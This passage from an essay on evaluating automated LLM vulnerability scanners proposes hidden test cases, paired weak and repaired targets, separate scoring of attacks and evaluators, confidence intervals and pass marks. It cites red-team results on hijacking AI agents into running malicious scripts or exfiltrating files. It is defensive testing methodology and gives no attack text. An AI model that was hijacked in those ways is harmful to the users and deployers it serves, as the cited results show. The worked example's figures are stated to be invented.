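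Faulty cases are common enough to justify these checks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*). Princeton researchers found grading errors in a customer service benchmark that made some agents look overconfident when they had answered correctly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST warn evaluators about this problem.

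The test cases should stay secret until the results are out, because vendors can tune a scanner to any case they have seen. After each round, the host should publish perhaps a third of the cases with their answers and replace them. Outsiders could then look for mistakes, as tool makers did with the OWASP Benchmark, and the host could use the unpublished cases to compare rounds. Cases are harder to keep secret when a scanner runs on its maker's servers, since the maker could read the targets' replies in its logs. The host would have to run such a scanner in isolation or treat every case used to test it as published.

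### Running the scanners

The tester should run each scanner at three levels of set-up, because a buyer who spends an afternoon on it will get different results from an expert. At the first level, the tester provides only the target's address and keeps the default settings. At the second, the tester adds information any owner would have, such as a login, a description of the application, its rules and a list of its tools. At the third, the maker's staff can tune the scanner on practice cases for a fixed number of hours, and the tester then runs it on the hidden cases.

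CAISI separated practice from testing this way in an experiment published in January 2025. It worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried them on tasks the team had set aside. On those tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent, a gain that could not come from attacks that worked only on the practice tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. A scanner's third-level score should likewise come from tasks that were not used to develop its attacks.

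The tester should fix and record the version of everything that could affect a score: the scanner, the attacker model, the evaluator model, and the target and its settings. The tester should also save every response. If the scanner's maker later improves the evaluator, anyone can use it to relabel the saved responses and see how much of a change in the score comes from labelling.

Most LLM scanners report a success rate, so the tester also has to decide in advance what rate counts as finding a weakness. One reported success in 100 attempts is too low a threshold, because false alarms alone can easily reach it. With a threshold of eight and independent attempts, a scanner whose evaluator has s = 0.9 and f = 0.03 will flag about 1 per cent of targets that resist every attack, about a tenth of those on which 2 per cent of attacks work, and nearly all of those on which 20 per cent work. If a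 scanner has its own threshold, the tester should use it, because customers will see results based on it.

Every scan needs repeating, preferably at least five times. In their study of AI agents, the Princeton researchers ran each task five times and distinguished agents that always fail on the same tasks from agents that fail on different tasks each time. This distinction is useful for scanners too. A scanner that finds the same 32 of 40 weaknesses in every run will never find the other eight. A scanner that has an 80 per cent chance of finding each weakness, independently in each run, would miss on average only 4 per cent of them over two runs.

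Repeating attacks can also show how much targets vary in vulnerability. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks once each, the average success rate was 57 per cent. With 25 attempts, it rose to 80 per cent. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have been close to 100 per cent, so some must have been far more resistant than others.

### Marking the results

The attacks and the evaluator need separate scores. The attack score is the share of weak targets on which at least one attack worked, according to the target's own records. The evaluator's score consists of its sensitivity and false-positive rate on the saved responses. A combined score would not show whether the scanner missed a weakness because its attacks failed, which calls for better prompts, or because its evaluator misjudged a response, which calls for a better evaluator.

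The tester should also report each class of weakness separately. In CAISI's five tasks, getting the agent to run a malicious script was likely to succeed and dangerous, while stealing large files seldom worked but would do serious harm. The 57 per cent average hides both facts. Different buyers also care about different classes. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank, where a tester who brings lockpicks can check the doors, but the lockpicks may get in the way of testing whether employees can be tricked. A buyer should therefore list the threats first and compare scanners on those.

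Reviewers should then read a random sample of the responses, including some that the scanner did not flag, without seeing its labels. Suppose a scan produces 4,000 responses and the scanner flags 400. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged responses and find 60 real successes, which implies about 240 among all 400. They also read 200 of the 3,600 unflagged responses and find four real successes, which implies about 72 among all 3,600. The evaluator therefore caught about 240 of 312 successes, an estimated recall of 77 per cent.

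That estimate is still rough. Four successes in 200 are consistent with about 28 to 181 missed successes among the unflagged responses, so recall could be anywhere from 57 to 90 per cent, even before allowing for uncertainty in the first sample. Reviewers can learn more in the same reading time by running a second evaluator, as Erez and colleagues did, and reading a larger share of the responses on which the two disagree. They would have to weight the results to correct for this oversampling, and they would still need a random sample of the responses on which both evaluators agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

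An evaluation should also report staff time. Suto's formula assumed a fixed 15 minutes for every error. Timing the people who do the work would be better, with separate totals for set-up, checking findings and merging duplicates. A buyer can then multiply the hours by local wages and add the cost of the models.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs two scanners on 40 pairs in one class of weakness, such as agents releasing another customer's data. The tester counts a weakness as reported if the scanner reports it in at least three of five runs. The table shows invented results.

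| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the weak version only | 32 | 28 |
| Reported both versions | 4 | 2 |
| Reported neither | 3 | 10 |
| Reported the repaired version only | 1 | 0 |

Tool A distinguished between the two items in 32 of the 40 pairs, a discrimination rate of 80 per cent. Tool B's rate was 70 per cent, and random guessing would give about 25 per cent. The rate here is a share of all the pairs, whereas in SATE V it was a share of the flaws found.

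Forty pairs are a small sample of all the weaknesses of this class that a tester could have planted. With p̂ for the measured rate and n for the number of pairs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives intervals of about 65 to 90 per cent for Tool A and about 55 to 82 per cent for Tool B. Running each scanner five times on the 40 pairs does not narrow the intervals as testing 200 different pairs would, because repeated scans of one pair provide little information about how a scanner would do on other pairs.

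Both tools are clearly better than a coin toss, but the test cannot rank them. Overlapping intervals would not be enough to prove this, since both tools faced the same pairs and a direct comparison can be more sensitive. In a direct comparison, only the pairs on which the tools differ count. The best case for Tool A is that it told apart all of Tool B's 28 pairs and four more. If the tools were equally good, each of those four pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that all four favoured the same tool would be:

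2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

Researchers usually call a difference real only if equally good tools would produce one at least that large less than 1 time in 20. The evidence is weaker still if the tools differed on more pairs, with eight favouring Tool A and four favouring Tool B, because equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven 39 per cent of the time.

The tester would need about 300 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of ten points if the tools' successes were unrelated, and roughly half as many if the tools differed on only a fifth of the pairs. Few hosts could run 300 pairs in every class. Ten classes of 40 pairs would be enough for an overall ranking, but the top tool might do badly on the one class a buyer is worried about. It would often be more honest to publish the intervals and leave close tools unranked.

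In the rest of the table, Tool A reported 36 of the weak versions and Tool B reported 30, but Tool A also flagged five repaired versions and Tool B flagged two. Suppose the targets' records show that Tool A's attacks worked on 38 of the weak versions and Tool B's on 39. Then Tool B's attacks are at least as good as Tool A's, and its evaluator caused nearly all its misses. A team that can replace the evaluator might reasonably choose Tool B.

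A single buyer can run a much smaller version, with perhaps ten pairs built from a test copy of the company's own application. A scanner that tells none of the pairs apart probably has a true rate below about 28 per cent, and the buyer can reject it. One that tells all ten apart probably has a true rate above 72 per cent. Ten pairs are too few to show which of two good scanners is better, but the buyer can then choose between them by price and staff time.

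### A pass mark for each category

Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set minimum standards for scanners. If a scanner's evaluator falls below a certain accuracy for a set of vulnerabilities, the scanner should not qualify for detecting them, even if its test suite includes them. This would stop vendors from claiming to cover vulnerabilities just because they have probes for them.

The choice of minimum accuracy would make a large difference. In the tests by Erez and colleagues, the default evaluators in garak 0.13.2 would have passed in five of the nine categories discussed earlier with a minimum of 80 per cent, but in only two, package hallucination and antivirus signatures, with a minimum of 90 per cent. Garak has changed since, so these results illustrate the rule and do not describe the current tool.

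The proposal needs two changes. First, it should replace the accuracy threshold with a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-positive rate, because when few attacks work, an evaluator that never reported anything could be accurate enough to pass. Second, it should also require the scanner to reach a minimum discrimination rate on planted weaknesses, because even a good evaluator has nothing to detect if the scanner's attacks are too weak to trigger anything.

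The rule should also allow for chance. If the host requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach a minimum discrimination rate of 70 per cent, a scanner has to tell apart 34 of 40 pairs. Tool A, which told apart 32 (80 per cent), would fail. This is strict, but a scanner that fails would only have to list the category as untested, and a false claim of coverage could do more harm.

### Who should run the test

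Neither the host of an evaluation nor the people who write its test cases should sell a scanner. Otherwise readers have to trust the host's assurance that nobody gained an advantage, as they did with GrammaTech in NIST's sixth trial.

Brokman and colleagues suggest a shared platform where developers upload their scanners, compare them with others and follow their progress as the tests change. A platform would produce results much faster than NIST's trials did. But a developer who could upload a new version every day could tune the scanner to the hidden test cases using only the scores. The host should therefore limit each developer to one or two official entries per round and provide separate practice cases.

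NIST has experience with both security tools and hidden tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests AI models on data they have not seen. It begins with models that process images and text, not with scanners. In a test of scanners, NIST would also have to name the tools, which it did not do in its earlier trials. Some vendors might then refuse to take part, but NIST could still test open-source scanners such as garak and PyRIT.

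### Objections

**Success depends on the deployer's policy.** The same reply can be acceptable in one application and a failure in another, so no single answer key can cover both. Evaluators can adapt the practice by writing a policy for each target and giving it to every scanner. The two halves of a pair can even differ only in their policy. If the same model gives the same replies to novelists in one half and to children in the other, a scanner that ignores the policy will flag both or neither, and its discrimination rate will be zero.

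Some classes will have to be dropped. If two careful reviewers with the policy in front of them cannot agree whether a reply breaks it, there is no ground truth to score a scanner against. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score by machine. A test made up of missing permission checks would have that bias, so its host should not present the result as a measure of how well a scanner detects manipulative or misleading advice.

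**Models can change during testing.** When comparing scanners, the host can easily avoid this by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy of its weights. If the target has to be a rented model, the host can alternate the scanners over the same few days and send a fixed set of control prompts before and after. If the answers to those prompts change noticeably, the host should repeat the comparison.

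A score does not stay valid indefinitely, so a published result should include a date and the versions of the target and the scanner. The host should repeat the test when either changes substantially.

**A planted weakness may not resemble a natural one.** This is the most serious objection, because injected bugs raised the static analysers' scores and changed their ranking in NIST's sixth trial. The objection is manageable for flaws in the application around a model, because developers do forget permission checks and a host can copy the planted flaws from published incidents.

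Scanners are much harder to evaluate on weaknesses in the model itself. A researcher could train a model to comply with one kind of request it should refuse, but that weakness may be more uniform and easier to find than the accidental gaps that ordinary training leaves. Researchers could instead pair an old version of a model, which a known jailbreak defeats, with a newer version that resists it. The old version's weakness is natural, but the newer version is not a clean control, because a scanner that flags it may have found a real weakness. In CAISI's experiment, the Claude model resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, yet new attacks defeated it most of the time.

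For a model's general tendencies, the discrimination rate should count only the specific attack that the newer version resists. To measure anything broader, the host would have to give up planted pairs and instead measure the share of known, confirmed weaknesses that each scanner finds and its precision when people check the findings. Neither measure would reveal weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

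**Developers train their scanners on published tests.** Using hidden cases and renewing them solves most of this problem. The host should drop any permanent public leaderboard with fixed cases, but public cases are still useful for practice and for finding errors in the test. The host can also run every scanner on old public cases and new hidden ones of similar difficulty. If a scanner tells apart 95 per cent of the public pairs and 60 per cent of the hidden ones, a buyer should expect a result closer to 60 per cent.
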